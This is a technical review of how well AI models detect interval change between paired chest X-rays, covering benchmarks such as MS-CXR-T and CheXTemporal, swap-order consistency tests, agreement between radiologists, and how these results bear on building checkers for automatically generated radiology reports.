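The usual test for such classifiers is MS-CXR-T, which Bannur and colleagues released in 2023. It has 1,326 image pairs from 800 patients and covers five findings, each labelled improving, stable or worsening. Researchers report macro-accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the three classes, so a program that always predicted "stable" would score 33.3%.

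The table gives results for BioViL-T after training on each finding separately. The last column is for a version from *Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays* (2026). That version uses TILA, a method that trains the model on each pair of films in both orders.

| Finding | Pairs | Improving / stable / worsening | BioViL-T, 2023 | With TILA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidation | 201 | 14% / 42% / 44% | 61.1% | 63.3% |
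| Pleural effusion | 411 | 19% / 49% / 32% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| Pneumonia | 237 | 8% / 25% / 67% | 61.9% | 67.1% |
| Pneumothorax | 211 | 15% / 55% / 30% | 42.6% | 52.3% |
| Edema | 266 | 31% / 26% / 43% | 68.5% | 70.9% |

In 2023, BioViL-T did little better on pneumothorax than always giving the same answer would, possibly in part because it had only 3,795 training pairs for that finding, compared with 26,320 for effusion. Three years later, the average over the five findings had risen only from 60.2% to 64.1%.

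General-purpose models now reach similar scores. *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives 67.3% for Gemini 3.0 Flash, 65.7% for the small medical model MedGemma 1.5 4B and 62.9% for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Larger models were not reliably better. The 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma 1 scored 50.1%, and the 4-billion version 61.1%. Google's researchers warn that prompt wording sometimes made a large difference on their benchmarks. They list 68.5% as the best outside result, which matches BioViL-T's score for edema alone. BioViL-T's average of 60.2% would be a fairer comparison, and four of the Google models beat it.

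MS-CXR-T is easier than real reports in one respect, because Bannur and colleagues left out studies in which the same finding had changed differently in different places, such as a growing left effusion with a stable right one. A checker would have to handle these cases, in which a generator can easily report a change on the wrong side.

### A harder test with labels from the images

*CheXTemporal* includes such cases. Seven physicians with radiology training compared pairs of films for one named finding at a time, without seeing the reports. They drew boxes around each affected region and labelled it new, worse, stable, improved or resolved. The expert-labelled part of the dataset has 1,787 labels and 3,420 boxes for 197 patients. It covers 11 findings, including atelectasis, which MS-CXR-T lacks, and draws on three collections of chest X-rays.

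The researchers tested five existing models without further training by matching each pair of films against phrases that describe change. They also trained two models on about 246,000 examples that a language model had labelled by comparing reports. These were a simple classifier built on BioViL-T and a model called Prog-JEPA. Prog-JEPA receives both films and a question about the finding, predicts a numerical summary of the answer, and picks the sentence closest to that summary from a set of five, one for each label. The table gives F1 for these two models and two of the existing ones on the 1,239 cases with a single correct label.

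| Model | Improved | Stable | Worse | New | Resolved | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioViL-T | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| TILA | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Simple classifier | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| Prog-JEPA | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Always "stable" | 0 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

BioViL-T was the best of the five existing models, but it missed most stable cases. It labelled 111 cases "stable", while the radiologists labelled 509, and judging from its F1, only about 45 of the 111 were right. A checker built on it would wrongly flag more than 90% of true "unchanged" statements. Report generators tend to write "unchanged" too often, so many of the flags would only reflect the opposite biases of the two programs.

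Training removed most of this bias, but the results are still weak. Prog-JEPA was right in 48.1% of the single-label cases, compared with 41.1% for always answering "stable". On 339 pairs from MS-CXR-T, it was right in 54.9%, compared with 48.4% for always answering "worsening".

The boxes can be used to test whether a model finds the change in the right place. The researchers mapped how well each part of the current film matched a description of the change, and scored the maps on a scale where 0.5 is chance. BioViL-T scored 0.504 and Prog-JEPA 0.540, although Prog-JEPA reached 0.672 for worsening findings. The maps don't capture everything that Prog-JEPA uses to produce its answer, but these results give no evidence that a checker could reliably tell whether the right or the left effusion had grown.

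### Asking a general-purpose model

*MI-CXR* (Cho, Han and Do, 2026) tested 14 models on multiple-choice questions about series of five chest X-rays. The models averaged 29.3% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. They did much better when the question named two visits and asked only what had changed between them. On these simpler questions, GPT-5.2 chose the correct description out of five 76.5% of the time, Gemini 3.0 Pro 74.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 60.1%. All 14 published scores for them are consistent with a set of 183 questions, which would give GPT-5.2's score a margin of error of about six percentage points.

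A checker should therefore give the model one pair of films and one finding at a time. It may not reach 76.5%, because it has to judge a single statement, whereas a model answering a multiple-choice question can rule out options. The correct answers in the test came from annotations of radiology reports, not from a fresh reading of the films. But newer general-purpose models may do better than the ones tested.

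Cho and colleagues also found that models choose a direction when the evidence is weak. When the models first had to describe each interval, they often called a difference marginal or ambiguous but still answered with a definite change. A checker that let the classifier answer "unclear" could avoid some false alarms but would leave more statements unchecked.

Tang and colleagues note that much less of this research covers pairs of CT scans. *A Vision-language Framework for Comparative Reasoning in Radiology* (2026) gives a CT example in which a ground-glass opacity, a faint haze in the lung, had resolved. The paper's model reported this correctly, but a baseline model reported that the disease had spread. A checker built on the baseline would have flagged a correct report as false, though one example can't show how often this happens.

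### Swapping the two films

A tester can detect some false statements of change without any labels by swapping the order of the two films. If an effusion grew between Monday and Wednesday, a model that receives Wednesday's film as the earlier one should report that the effusion shrank. "New" should become "resolved", and "stable" should stay the same. If the model outputs "increased" for both orders, at least one of those outputs is wrong.

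Zhang and colleagues tried this test on Libra with one patient, and Libra passed. Its report after the swap closely resembled the original description of the earlier film. This is a good sign, but the case was easy because the effusion and pneumonia were visible on only one film. A finding that appears on both films but is larger on one would test comparison better.

*Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays* applies the test to all of MS-CXR-T. It measures accuracy with the images in their normal order, accuracy with the order reversed and the labels swapped to match, and the share of cases the model gets right in both orders. The last two rows of the table are calculated for comparison.

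| Model | Normal order | Reversed order | Right in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioViL-T, no training for the task | 37.4% | 38.4% | 11.8% |
| BioViL-T, trained | 60.1% | 53.1% | 42.2% |
| BioViL-T, trained with TILA | 64.1% | 63.7% | 57.4% |
| Random guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 11.1% |
| Always "stable" | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Without training for the task, BioViL-T was right in both orders about as often as random guessing. Even after ordinary training, about 30% of the answers it got right in one order were wrong in the other. Ordinary accuracy therefore overstates how well a model identifies the direction of change.

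TILA trains the model on both orders. If y is the correct label and y′ is the same label with "improving" and "worsening" exchanged, the main part of the loss is

½ × [ loss(prior, current; y) + loss(current, prior; y′) ]

A second term penalises the model if its probabilities in the two orders are not mirror images. TILA can also average the two orders when it makes a prediction. Suppose the model gives these probabilities for an effusion:

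| Order | Improving | Stable | Worsening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Reversed, with the labels exchanged back | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.425 | 0.375 |

With the images in their normal order, the model would have predicted "worsening", but averaging changes the prediction to "stable". In the published results, averaging greatly improved the models that had not been trained with TILA, raising BioViL-T's score from 37.4% to 49.0%. It made little difference to models trained with TILA.

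The swap test favors the answer "stable", which stays the same when the two images are swapped. A model that calls every finding stable never contradicts itself, so it gets a perfect score if the tester has no labels. Even with labels, it is right in both orders three times as often as random guessing. The researchers ran into this problem in training, where the model could settle on "stable" for most cases if they introduced the reversed pairs too early. They therefore began with ordinary training and added the reversed pairs later.

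The test also assumes that disease looks much the same when it grows as when it shrinks. This is roughly true of the size of an effusion or a pneumothorax, but less so of surgery or scarring, where reversing the order of the films shows a change that could not happen in a patient.

It isn't clear how well TILA's benefit carries over to other data. On data from a Korean hospital, it raised BioViL-T's accuracy from 55.6% to 66.1% in the normal order and from 30.7% to 54.6% for both orders together. But on *CheXTemporal*, where neither model had further training, TILA scored below the original BioViL-T.

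When a report states only that there is "no interval change", a program can check it by detecting whether anything changed, without determining the direction. The same study tested how often a model ranked a changed pair of films above an unchanged one. TILA did so 77% of the time at the Korean hospital and 70% on ReXGradient, compared with 73% and 57% for BioViL-T. The labels came from keywords in the reports, so these results, too, partly measure agreement with what radiologists chose to write.

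### How often radiologists agree about change

The labels in MS-CXR-T come from text, and a program extracted most of them from radiologists' reports for Chest ImaGenome. Bannur and colleagues had a radiologist, who could see the report and the sentence behind each label, accept or reject each candidate. They then matched the labels to pairs of images. The radiologist who wrote the report may have known the patient's symptoms or looked at other films, so a classifier's output can differ from the label and still be correct for the two films it received.

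The researchers later had a radiologist relabel some of the pairs using only the images. BioViL-T's predictions were worse on the pairs where the new label differed from the old one, so some of its apparent errors are cases where experts also disagree.

*CheXTemporal* measures how common such disagreement is. A second radiologist labelled cases without seeing the first one's answers. Each radiologist gave only one label in 305 of these cases. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

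| The two radiologists' labels | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 167 | 55% |
| One "stable", the other a change | About 108 | 35% |
| Same direction, such as "new" and "worse" | About 19 | 6% |
| Opposite directions | 11 | 4% |

Cohen's kappa between the radiologists was 0.34, which is low. It was 0.54 for whether a finding had worsened or newly appeared, and 0.33 for whether it had changed at all. The radiologists mostly agreed on the direction of a change when they both saw one, but they often disagreed about whether a small difference counted as a change.

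The classifiers' results look better when compared with how often radiologists agree with each other. Prog-JEPA matched the radiologists' labels in 48% of cases, and a second radiologist did so in 55%. These figures come from different sets of cases, so the comparison is rough, but a much higher score on these labels might not mean much. A better test would use only pairs on which several radiologists agree.

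The results also suggest how to set up a checker. When a report describes a finding as "unchanged" and the classifier predicts slight growth, the disagreement may only be a difference of opinion. The report is more likely to be wrong if it lists the finding as "decreased" and the classifier predicts growth, since two radiologists rarely contradict each other in this way. A checker that flagged only opposite directions would raise fewer false alarms, but it would miss every case where an effusion had clearly grown and the report called it "unchanged". A reasonable compromise is to flag every reversal, and to flag disagreements over whether a finding is stable only when the classifier is very confident.

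Differences in posture and breathing between X-rays can mimic disease, which makes it harder to judge whether a finding is stable. Radiologists allow for these differences. In one report reproduced in *Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays*, the radiologist described large effusions as "grossly stable" given the patient's different position. A classifier that relied only on the larger shadow would wrongly flag that statement as false.

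Bannur and colleagues tried aligning the two images before comparing them, but this barely improved the older BioViL model. They also rotated the earlier image and found that BioViL-T still attended to the matching part of the body. Rotation moves the shadows but doesn't alter their size and density as a change of posture or breath does, so the rotation test doesn't show that the model can distinguish such effects from disease.

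### Statements that vary between repeated reports

RadFlag, a 2024 method, needs no image classifier. It has the generator write several reports on the same images and flags claims that few of them support. Like the consistency check for single-image models, it can miss a false claim if the claim is a stock phrase that recurs in every report.

Checking whether repeated reports agree can pass a false statement that a model writes out of habit and reject a true one that it is unsure of. Suppose a statement passes if at least seven of ten repeated reports agree with it. One model writes "unchanged" for effusions 90% of the time, whatever the films show. Its statement passes in about 99% of cases, including those where the effusion has grown. Another model compares the films and correctly rates "increased" as most likely, but writes it only half the time. That statement passes in just 17% of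 cases.

It would be more informative to repeat the test with a different prior film, one from the same patient that shows clear lungs, and check whether "unchanged" becomes "new". If the model still wrote "unchanged" in nine reports out of ten, the word could not have come from comparing the films. The replacement has to look obviously different from the current film, because "unchanged" would be correct if the two looked the same.
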